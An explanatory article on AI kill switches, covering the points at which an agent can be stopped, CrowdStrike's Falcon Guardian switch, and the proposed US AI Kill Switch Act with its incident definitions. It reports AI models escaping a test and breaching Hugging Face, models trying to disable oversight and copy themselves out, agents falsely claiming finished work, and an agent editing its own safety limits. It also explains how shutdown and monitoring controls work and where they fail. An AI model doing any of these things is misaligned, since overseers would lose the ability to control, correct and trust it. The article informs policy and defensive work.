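# Company and government kill switches for AI: CrowdStrike's product and the 2026 proposals for shutdown powers in law

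## Where an AI agent can be stopped

An AI kill switch is any way for people to stop an AI system quickly. In 2026 at least two security companies began selling products under that name, and politicians in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would let a government order the shutdown of an AI model or of the data centre running it. Much of the concern behind the products and the proposals is about AI agents, which are software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools, files and accounts. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to fix a fault in a program will read the code, change it, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, often with nobody watching each step.

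Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that there is no red button to shut off AI. An agent has several parts, usually on computers that belong to different organisations. People can stop it in several places, and the place they choose determines who has to act and who else loses service.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. At a workshop that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attended, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop".

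Training produces the model, which is a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email.

The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic uses the word mainly for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) uses it more broadly, for the software and settings that let a model receive information, use tools, keep track of its work and resume it later. The broader sense is more useful here because a person can end a program without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

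Tools are the actions the harness can carry out when the model calls for them, such as running a command, searching the web or filing an expense claim. The environment is the machine where this happens and the files and systems that machine can reach. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

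Different people often control accounts and permissions. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) observes that agents often work with the full permissions of the users they serve. If an employee can read the customer database, so can the agent, and the database cannot easily distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's.

### One request, from the laptop to the data centre and back

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks a coding agent on an office laptop to add a diagram to a project's documentation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles this kind of request.

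The harness runs on the laptop as an ordinary program. It combines standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and what the agent may do there, and finally the programmer's request into one text. It sends this text over the internet with a credential that the server uses to identify whose request it is. In many offices the text first passes through an AI gateway, a checkpoint where the organisation can block its traffic to AI models.

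In the data centre, a server arranges the bundle into a prompt, converts the prompt into tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text) and runs inference. The output streams back to the laptop as the model produces it. It may be a finished answer, but early in a task it is more likely to be a request for a tool call, such as running a command that displays the existing documentation. The harness on the laptop, not the model, runs the command and adds the result to its record of the conversation. It then sends the whole record back to the data centre for the next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message to the programmer.

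Codex sends the entire conversation with each request because its requests are stateless, meaning that the server does not rely on anything it kept from earlier ones. The record of the task is therefore stored on the laptop, and the model does no work on the task between requests. Breaking the loop at any point prevents the model from choosing another step, but it does not undo steps already taken, and a command already running on the laptop may still finish.

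The model in this example is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over the network without holding the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The harness can stay much the same in either case. Bolin explains that the address Codex sends requests to is a setting, and that the program works with any server that implements the same interface. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on a server in its own building, the programmer's request would never leave the building, and no outside company could refuse it.

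### The points along the path

The nearest place to stop the agent is its process, the running program on the laptop. The programmer can end it by closing the window, and the company's security team can end it remotely if the laptop has a sensor, a security program that watches activity on a device and can block it. Almost everything else on the laptop, including the programmer's email, keeps running. Unless something blocks a relaunch, however, a person or a scheduled job can start the agent again, and a harness that saved its record can pick up where it left off. Agents also hand parts of a task to subagents, which Anthropic describes as other instances of the model working in parallel, and any that run as separate processes must be stopped too.

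A security team can instead isolate the laptop from the network. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* covers such tools for endpoints, meaning the laptops, servers and other devices that an organisation manages. The agent's process may keep running, but it can no longer reach the hosted model or the company's other systems. The programmer also loses email, shared files and everything else that needs a connection. An agent that uses an open-weight model stored on the laptop could keep working on the files there.

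Revoking credentials works at any distance from the machine. The coding agent uses at least two kinds. One is the key for the model's server, without which its requests fail and the loop stops. The others give it access to tools and accounts, such as the code store or the customer database. If it loses only those, it can still call the model and edit local files, but it cannot reach the systems that the accounts protect. Whoever administers the accounts can revoke the credentials. This is usually the insurer's own IT staff, although the outside service that issued a key can also cancel it.

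Revoking an agent's credential can also cut off other people and programs that share it. Nnaa points out in *What Happens When an AI Agent Goes Rogue*, a post for a company in this market, that replacing a shared key stops every agent that uses it, including those that were behaving properly. If the agent uses a programmer's own login, the programmer is locked out too. Some vendors therefore propose giving each agent its own identity. CrowdStrike sells a service that grants an agent access when needed and withdraws it afterwards, so that a company can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

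The insurer can block traffic at the AI gateway, which is where CrowdStrike's kill switch of November 2026 acts. CrowdStrike's page on *AI Detection and Response* describes the switch as a way to cut off access to chosen models and providers, with blocking by type of agent still to come. Blocking a whole model cuts off every employee whose agent or chatbot reaches it through the gateway. People outside the insurer are unaffected because the control leaves the model's provider running, as EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports. The block also has no effect on traffic that bypasses the gateway.

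Beyond the gateway, the model's developer has control. It can close the insurer's account, which ends every use the insurer makes of the model. A chatbot that answers policyholders' questions would stop working along with the coding agent, but other customers would not be affected. A developer can also be more selective, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to be able to suspend a single account, a single user or a particular pattern of use. The insurer could still connect its harness to another developer's model.

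The developer can also stop inference for everyone, which the bill lists separately from ending users' access. After ending access, a developer can keep running the model for its own staff and tests, and a model still in testing may have no customers to cut off. Stopping inference ends this internal use too. With either step, all customers lose the model at once, along with any products built on it that can't switch to another model. If a cloud company also offers the model from its own computers, the developer needs that company's cooperation or a technical means of reaching those copies.

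The last point at which an agent can be stopped is the power supply and the hardware. The data centre's operator can switch off servers or the whole site. This is the least selective control, since a large data centre may run many models along with the websites, records and business software of unrelated companies. It may also fail to stop the model. Axios reported that companies can turn off individual servers, but that the strongest AI systems run across many computers and so can't be shut down by unplugging one machine.

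### Why stopping one copy leaves the others running

Model weights are data, so they can exist in many places at once. To run a model, a server loads a copy of the weights into its memory. Stopping inference clears that memory, but the stored file remains and the server can load it again. Deleting the file removes only that copy, and any others will still work.

Developers of popular models run many copies to serve all their customers. A series of faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 illustrates how separate these copies can be. The company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. An error in setting up the servers with Google's chips corrupted some of their output. A separate routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in its worst hour. A shutdown that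 reached only some of the servers would likewise leave the others running. The agent on the insurer's laptop might get its next answer from a different group of machines, and the programmer might not notice.

The developer of a hosted model knows, or should know, where its copies are, and can stop them all unless someone has stolen one. With an open-weight model, the developer has no complete list of copies. It can take down the download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work. A model that obtained its own weights without permission and could run them elsewhere would raise the same difficulty, and the American bill lists this kind of unauthorised access as an example of lost control.

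### Throttling, suspending and shutting down

An AI system can be stopped partly or completely. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the American bill's two sponsors, describes a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill does not define "throttle", "suspend" or "shut down", but its list of measures and the words' ordinary meanings make the differences fairly clear.

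A developer can throttle a system by limiting how fast the model produces output, how many people may use it or how much computing power it gets. The insurer's coding agent would still work, but slowly. At one call to the model a minute, a task that needs 300 calls would take about five hours. The bill also lists disabling a single capability, so that a model could no longer browse the web, for instance, but could still write code.

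Suspending a system stops it but leaves everything in place for a restart. A developer might suspend an account for two days while staff find out what an agent has been doing. Shutting a system down takes it out of service with no expectation that it will return, so bringing it back requires a new decision. Shutting down a system does not delete it. A company that received an emergency order under the bill would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need to work out what went wrong. The bill also provides for moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, so users would not necessarily lose service.

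The same distinctions apply inside a company. The insurer could limit the rate of requests at its gateway, suspend one agent's credentials during an inquiry, or remove the agent from its laptops for good.

### Two meanings of "AI kill switch"

In 2026 news coverage, "AI kill switch" has two meanings, which sometimes appear in the same story, as in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). Security companies use the term in their marketing for a control that an organisation holds over the agents on its own systems. JetStream (2026) used it in July for a product that halts one agent and leaves the others running, and CrowdStrike used it in November. This kind of switch acts on the part of the path that runs from the laptop to the gateway.

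In politics, an AI kill switch is a legal power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that under the American proposal, the Department of Homeland Security would order a company to shut down a model and the company would carry out the technical steps, with no physical switch involved. The British proposal extends the idea to data centres. These powers would apply where the model runs, so a single order could affect every customer at once.

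## CrowdStrike's case: the company running the agents should hold the switch

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 at Fal.Con Europe, its customer conference in Barcelona. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, the company's product for watching and controlling AI agents on an organisation's own systems. CrowdStrike argues that the deployer, the organisation running the agents, should be able to stop them itself.

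That argument is fairly strong, but the product offered only part of such a switch on launch day. Customers could block access to AI models at a gateway, but CrowdStrike was still working on the function the name suggests, stopping a single agent on the machine where it runs.

### How Falcon Guardian finds and controls agents

CrowdStrike's Guardian grew out of Falcon AI Detection and Response, which went on general sale in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* explains that the earlier product dealt mainly with employees' use of AI and with attacks through prompts. CrowdStrike announced Guardian on 1 September 2026. The new product expanded the coverage of agents that run on Windows and macOS machines and added ways to enforce a company's rules on those agents.

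Guardian uses the Falcon sensor already on CrowdStrike customers' endpoints, so customers don't need a second program to watch agents. CrowdStrike claims that its technology is on hundreds of millions of devices and presents this reach as its main advantage over competitors.

The sensor first lists the agents on a company's systems. In its September launch announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) said the sensor finds both the agents the company knows about and "shadow" agents, which employees run without approval. The security team can see who deployed each agent and its security status, whether the agent is running or dormant.

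Guardian also connects an agent's behaviour to events on the device. An ordinary security log might show only that a programmer's account deleted a folder at 10:42, whether the programmer or a coding agent using that account did it. CrowdStrike says that Guardian traces the chain from the user's prompt, through the identity and the tool call, to each action that followed on the system. In the earlier insurance company example, an investigator could see that the programmer asked only for a diagram and that the agent ran the command that deleted the folder. CrowdStrike says the team can use the same record to work out the agent's "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could extend.

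Security teams can also list the agents allowed to run on managed devices, and Guardian blocks the rest. This keeps out tools that employees download without asking, but it does little about an approved agent that goes wrong. In an acquisition announcement quoted by Slashdot, CrowdStrike acknowledged that an agent with valid credentials and approved tools can still ignore instructions or claim to have done work it never completed.

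Guardian has to judge approved agents by their behaviour. CrowdStrike says Guardian detects attacks on agents and malicious actions by them. In Barcelona, CrowdStrike also announced a separate feature for spotting abnormal behaviour when an agent has broken no rule, and the use of "agent-level hooks" in Guardian. A hook is a point where a program pauses so that another program can inspect what it is about to do. In principle, a security tool can use a hook to refuse one command and leave the agent running, which would often be enough.

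### Who triggers the switch, and how access comes back

A person has to trigger the AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike wrote in a press release quoted by Slashdot that an authorised administrator starts the action and an audit trail records it.

At the insurer, an alert might warn that a coding agent is deleting files outside its project. An analyst checks the record of the agent's actions and decides that the alert is genuine. An administrator then blocks the model that the agent uses. The gateway refuses the agent's next request, which breaks the loop.

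A gateway block is a rule, so an administrator can restore access by withdrawing it. The agent may then be able to resume its task from the record on the laptop and continue whatever mistaken plan led to the block. To prevent this, the security team would need to clear that record or correct the agent's instructions before restoring access.

Leaving the decision to a person reduces the risk of a needless shutdown, but it takes time. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, suggests how little time there may be. Nobody can read an alert, check it and find an administrator in nine seconds, so a switch of this kind will do more to shorten a long incident than to prevent a quick one.

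CrowdStrike has automatic controls for faster cases. It says its identity service can revoke an agent's access before any damage occurs, when its detection software finds the agent misusing its permissions. The company also sells round-the-clock monitoring by its analysts, which would help a customer with nobody on duty at night. The customer would still need to decide in advance whether those analysts may cut off its agents or must call someone first.

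### What customers could use on launch day

CrowdStrike described the switch differently on different pages. In the press release, it wrote that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. Some news reports, including *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), presented these as functions of the new product.

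CrowdStrike's product page describes something narrower, the gateway block, and lists enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon". EconoTimes likewise reported on launch day that CrowdStrike planned to add termination on endpoints soon but had given no date, and that wider controls were still in development.

| Function | What it acts on | Status on 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted agents | Unapproved agents on managed devices | Part of Guardian since September |
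| Gateway block by model or provider | All use of that model or provider through the gateway | Available |
| Gateway block by type of agent | Every agent of that type that uses the gateway | "Coming soon" |
| Termination on the endpoint | An agent on the device where it runs | Planned, no date |
| Wider containment | Agents across endpoints, cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers | In development |

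The narrower description is more reliable because it fits CrowdStrike's other statements. CrowdStrike (2026) summarised its launch blog post as describing quick control over access to models and a foundation for coordinated containment of agents. In that post, which Deutscher quotes, product marketing director Michael Devins called the switch "the first step toward broader enforcement". Even in the press release, CrowdStrike used the future tense for its central promise that the switch "will give" the security team final control over a rogue agent.

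The product's recent history also supports this reading. In September CrowdStrike had promised the gateway but not yet released it. An interviewer asked AJ Shipley, the company's chief product officer, that month whether there was a kill switch for a rogue agent. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) reports that Shipley said the company did not have one, at least not in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. Two months later the gateway was generally available, and the first version of the switch worked through it. CrowdStrike may have shipped the gateway block first simply because it was the quickest part to finish.

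The gateway block is still a real control, and customers could use it immediately. HWSW's *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), a Hungarian report, also says the feature was available from the start of that week. According to EconoTimes, Guardian includes CrowdStrike's own gateway at no extra charge, and the switch can work through another company's gateway if the agent connects to one. The announcement did not give a price for Guardian as a whole.

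### What a block by model or provider also stops

A block on a model also stops agents that are working properly. Suppose 200 of the insurer's programmers use the coding agent, and a chatbot for policyholders and an agent that sorts claims letters rely on the same model. If one coding agent starts deleting files and the administrator blocks the model, the other 199 coding agents stop too, along with the chatbot and the claims sorting. Blocking the provider would also stop any work that uses the provider's other models.

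Enforcement by type of agent would reduce this damage, because the insurer could stop its coding agents and keep the chatbot and the claims agent running. It would still lose 199 coding agents that had done nothing wrong, since a type includes every running copy of that kind of agent. Only the endpoint termination that CrowdStrike has promised would let the insurer stop just the agent on the one laptop.

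A broad block is the right tool when an administrator needs to stop many agents at once without first finding each one. For example, an update to a model might make every agent that uses it behave badly, or an attacker might find an instruction that misleads all of them. The block is much less suitable for stopping a single rogue agent, the case CrowdStrike emphasised at the launch.

The administrator also has to know which models an agent can use. If its operators have given it a backup model, blocking the first model may only cause the agent to switch to the backup.

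The side effects may also discourage people from using the switch. An administrator who knows that a block will close the claims desk has good reason to wait for more evidence, while the agent keeps acting. A more precise switch would be easier to use early.

### Kurtz's argument for a switch in the deployer's hands

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's co-founder and chief executive, made much of the case for the product during a public argument about the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Kurtz disagreed. Sina's *CrowdStrike CEO：放慢AI开发也无法消除安全风险* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he invoked Pandora's box and said that slowing the development of powerful models would not remove their security risks.

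Kurtz argues that the present risks would remain if AI development slowed, and that companies running autonomous systems would still need protection (杨, 2026, *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体*). He is right about present agents. A pause in training new models would not stop an agent running on an existing model from deleting an insurer's files next week. But many people who want a slowdown are worried about stronger models that nobody has built yet, so someone could accept everything Kurtz says about present agents and still favour slower development.

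At the launch in November, Kurtz told CNBC that everybody was building agents and that until now there had been no button to turn them off. 杨, reporting the interview in Chinese, says that Kurtz compared the switch to a car's airbag. Carmakers fit airbags even though they design their cars to work properly. Kurtz argues that a company likewise needs a way to stop an agent that crosses a safety boundary, even if its makers designed it not to.

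The airbag comparison supports the point that even well-designed systems need protection. It describes the product less well, because an airbag inflates automatically in a fraction of a second, while the AI Kill Switch does nothing until an administrator decides to use it.

CrowdStrike's technical argument is that the deployer is best placed to see what an agent does. In September the company said that agents "reason, plan, and execute" on the endpoint, and that it is the only point of control with complete visibility of their actions. This is partly wrong for an agent with a hosted model, because the model runs in a data centre. But a sensor on the laptop can record which files changed and under whose account, while the model's developer sees only the text that the harness sends.

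The deployer also knows what its systems are for. In the September interview, Shipley said that only a customer would know how critical a particular asset is. A folder of old test data may look much like a folder of policy records to an outsider. This is probably the best reason for giving deployers a switch, because whether to stop an agent depends on what it is putting at risk and what else would stop with it. The same limit applies to a security company's hired analysts, who may understand the attack better than the customer but know less about the business.

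Kurtz also says that security companies, which used to guard mainly against outside threats, must now also keep customers' own agents from getting out of control. He cites the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models as a warning. *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he told the September conference that the agents' limited goal, not any security tool, had prevented worse damage.

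CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument, and Kurtz is open about it. 杨 reports that Kurtz called running agents safely a huge market opportunity for the company, and said customers had told Anthropic they needed CrowdStrike before they could deploy Anthropic's Claude Cowork. These are a seller's claims about demand for its own products, and they do not undermine the argument that a deployer should be able to stop its own agents. But that argument does not show that the deployer's switch should be the only one.

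### What a stop cannot undo

Apeksha Kaushik, a senior principal analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CSO Online that a kill switch is "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Slashdot quotes Kaushik explaining that a switch may prevent further actions without reversing what the agent has already done. The agent may have read confidential data, changed systems, sent messages or started payments. If the insurer's claims agent has sent the wrong letter to 300 policyholders, a block prevents the next letter, but the staff still have to contact them all.

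Kaushik added that how well a switch works depends on how quickly someone detects abnormal behaviour, which environments the tool covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security system. Analysts also told CSO Online that the product looked promising, but that how well it worked would become clear only after extensive use in live systems. They advised companies to combine it with tools for finding agents and monitoring their behaviour.

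CrowdStrike responds by selling those other tools as well. Guardian supplies the inventory and monitoring, and its record of an agent's actions can help staff find what they need to repair. This makes recovery quicker, though the customer still has to do the repairs.

CrowdStrike also tries to limit the damage an agent can do before anyone stops it. Shipley gave the example of a finance employee who asks an agent for a report. To produce it, the agent tries to open a developer's code repository that the employee has no right to open. CrowdStrike's identity service never gives an agent more rights than the employee has, so the attempt fails. Shipley conceded that the system is not foolproof. It also offers no protection when the employee has the right to delete something and the agent deletes it by mistake.

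### What Fiddler AI and Dreadnode would add

CrowdStrike announced the same day that it planned to buy two start-ups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Deutscher, citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives the total price as $495 million, including roughly $400 million for Fiddler.

Developers use Fiddler's software to test agents before release and to compare the risks of different models and settings. If a test goes wrong, they can retrace the agent's steps to find the one that caused the problem. Once an agent is in use, Fiddler's own models filter malicious prompts and harmful output. The company says this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. A filter this fast could stop some harmful steps long before an administrator could act, if it recognises them.

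Kurtz calls Fiddler a "flight recorder" for agents and says it will let a company explain to a regulator or its own board what an agent did and why. Explaining why is harder. A log can show which command an agent ran, but the agent's written reasoning may not include everything that led to the command.

Dreadnode tests agents by simulating attacks on them, and says its platform uses more than 100 techniques. The platform also looks for weaknesses in the servers that connect many agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It ranks problems by severity so that administrators can fix the worst first. CrowdStrike plans to use the results in Guardian to recommend improvements. Neither purchase would make the kill switch more precise, but better testing and monitoring could mean that customers need it less often and notice sooner when they do.

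### Rival switches and where they act

Several companies compete to sell this kind of control. Axios reported in September that companies were experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need. The products differ in what they stop, and their marketing does not always make this clear.

JetStream's July 2026 product halts one agent at a time. CrowdStrike has promised that its endpoint control will do the same, which CrowdStrike's gateway block cannot yet do.

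Straiker, another security company, also offers to stop individual agents. Parth Shah's *The Agentic Kill Switch* (2026), a post on Straiker's website, describes a human-operated control that takes compromised or misbehaving agents offline in seconds. The post calls it the industry's first AI kill switch, although JetStream was already using the term in July. "Offline" could mean that the tool ends the agent's process, revokes its credentials or blocks its access to the model. A buyer would need to ask which, because an agent cut off only from the model may leave valid credentials behind.

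Straiker makes a similar case to CrowdStrike's for giving customers their own switch. SecurityBrief US quotes its chief executive, Ankur Shah, as saying that every enterprise with AI agents will eventually face one that goes rogue, and that opening a support ticket is not a plan for software that works outside business hours. The promised shutdown in "seconds" helps most after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to act.

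Lichtenberg reported in May that ServiceNow wanted to be the kill switch for its customers' agents. Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to manage IT requests and other internal processes, so it is better placed to withdraw an agent's permissions and approvals than to end a program on a laptop. A customer could combine such a control with CrowdStrike's gateway block to cut an agent off from both its model and company systems.

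## The American case: government should be able to order a developer to stop a model

Each of these products protects only the customers who buy it. If an update made a popular model dangerous everywhere, thousands of companies would each have to notice the problem and block the model, while its developer could stop it for all of them at once. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest developers to have this ability and would let the government order them to use it. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

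Lieu and Moran make a good case that the government should settle its procedure for an AI emergency before one happens. But their bill grants a narrower power than they describe. The government could order a shutdown only after an incident, and the largest daily fine would probably be less than a day's sales for the biggest developers.

Lieu's office published a draft of the bill dated 13 July, ten days before its introduction. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a Broadband Breakfast news article summarising the introduced version, gives the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and fines as the draft. Finer details here, such as the deadlines for an appeal, come from the draft.

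### Why Lieu and Moran want a government power

Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions. It also argues that no law requires developers to keep a working way to stop such systems. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.

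Their other main example comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

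In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) treats this episode as proof that the government needs a proper procedure, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Officials had to improvise with a trade law not designed for AI emergencies. The law set no risk thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers around the world.

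This argument should persuade even someone who doubts that AI systems will go rogue. The government has already caused a developer to take models offline, and it may well do so again whether or not Congress passes the bill. It would do better to act under rules that Congress has already debated.

Lieu also compares the power to product recalls. The Food and Drug Administration can order contaminated food off the shelves, and the road safety regulator can order recalls of defective cars. The comparison supports giving some agency authority over dangerous AI products, but it is a weaker guide to the consequences. A recalled car usually stays on the road until its owner can have it repaired, whereas a model that its developer shuts down stops working for every customer at once.

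The sponsors deny that the bill would hold back American AI companies. In an August interview with CNBC, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the bill would not slow companies down as they build their models and would matter only if a finished model turned out to have a catastrophic flaw. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, expects developers that can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster, because customers will trust them with more important work.

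PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five groups that endorsed the bill: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. All five work on AI policy or safety, and none is an AI developer.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports the bill on national security grounds. He points out that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI also supports the bill, calling it a great step, but wants more work on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

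Lieu also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. As Lieu describes the question, it covered only this half of the bill, so we don't know from the poll how many voters want the government to be able to order a shutdown.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

A company has to meet three conditions to fall under the bill:

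- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The $100 million is the price of the computing power on the American cloud market, as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines it, not what the company paid, so a developer with its own cheap chips gets no advantage. If renting one AI chip cost $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million hours, or about 104 days on 20,000 chips. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching the threshold.

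Most companies that use AI would fall outside the bill. The insurer in the earlier examples might collect billions of dollars in premiums, but it does not earn $500 million from the model behind its coding agents and chatbot. It would have no duties under the bill, but it would lose both if the government ordered the developer to stop the model.

A company that publishes a model's weights and offers no hosted service would probably also fall outside the bill, since people who download the weights run the model themselves. Lieu confirmed to CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called a difficult problem because people can change a model however they like once they have the weights. But the bill's three conditions apply to whoever operates a system, even if another company trained it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million by selling access to somebody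 else's open-weight model could meet all of them.

A developer that used its models only for its own work would not meet the bill's condition about offering them to others. The bill is less clear about a large developer that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the draft requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and it defines covered technology only by the cost of computing power. On that reading, a developer covered because of the model it sells would also need a switch for its internal model.

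The bill would also not apply to new companies immediately, because the revenue condition is based on the previous calendar year. A start-up that released its first powerful model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year would not fall under the bill until January 2028.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would write the rules, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the companies' national security capabilities and how developers make model weights available. CISA might therefore be able to bring some publishers of open weights under the law without a new vote in Congress. Personal, academic and other non-commercial use would remain exempt.

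### What a covered company must be able to do

CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. Either the company or the Secretary could identify an account for suspension because it poses a risk of a covered incident or breaks the law or the terms of service.

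The rule would be due within 90 days, and CISA would have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, companies could have a legal duty to maintain a switch by 31 March 2027 but no official advice on how to build one until 29 June. The draft does not require companies to test their switches, although CISA might be able to add this requirement in its rule.

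The draft would not oblige the Secretary to try throttling a model before ordering a shutdown, although Lieu sums up the graduated response as "restrict first". The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, but could decide against it. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would give a company grounds to challenge an excessive order.

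### The four kinds of covered incident

The power to issue an order depends on the definition of a covered incident. The draft lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
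- A loss of control occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft gives four examples of lost control. The system might disobey instructions in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure, change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own model weights. Events during structured testing do not count as covered incidents, which matters for the Hugging Face breach.

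Only incidents involving deaths or economic damage have to meet a threshold for harm, so the government could sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. For example, if a model hid its actions from its developer's monitoring software, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend it the same day, even if those actions had done no damage.

The lack of a threshold also makes the definition very broad. Suppose the insurer's coding agent runs on a covered model and, to finish the programmer's diagram, edits the settings file that limits which commands it can use. Even if nothing else happens, the agent has changed a safety restriction without permission, which is one of the draft's examples. Under a literal reading, the model's developer might have to report the edit to the government once it became aware of it. Agents probably do things like this fairly often, so CISA would need to explain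 which cases it wants reported.

A developer could reply that the agent had no unintended goal, because it was completing the diagram the programmer had asked for and only used a bad method. Lieu's own example raises the same difficulty. If he sent his son to buy milk with too little money, the boy would come home without milk, but an agent might rob a bank to make up the difference. The robbery would still serve the intended goal of buying milk. The definition of lost control refers to goals, but many of the failures that worry Lieu involve harmful means to an intended goal. The examples in the draft would cover some of these failures, and clearer wording could cover the rest.

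It is also unclear whether deliberate misuse counts as an incident. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers and caused enough deaths or damage, the attack might count because the developer did not intend it. But the phrase "a developer or operator" leaves room to argue about whose intentions matter, particularly if the criminal was running the agent and could count as its operator.

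### How an order would work

If a developer learned that one of its models had been hiding actions from its monitoring software, the developer would have to report the incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would then decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The draft sets no deadline for this decision and does not require the Secretary to wait for the developer's report, so the department could act earlier on information from another source. It could also subpoena documents and testimony.

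If the Secretary issued an order, the developer would have to carry it out and take three further steps as soon as practicable. It would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of the system's activity), tell the model's operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance itself, for example by inspecting the site or examining the telemetry. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the draft sets no deadline for it.

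The developer would have 48 hours, until noon on Saturday 20 March, to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A developer that used the full 48 hours might therefore wait until 25 March, a week after the order, for a reply.

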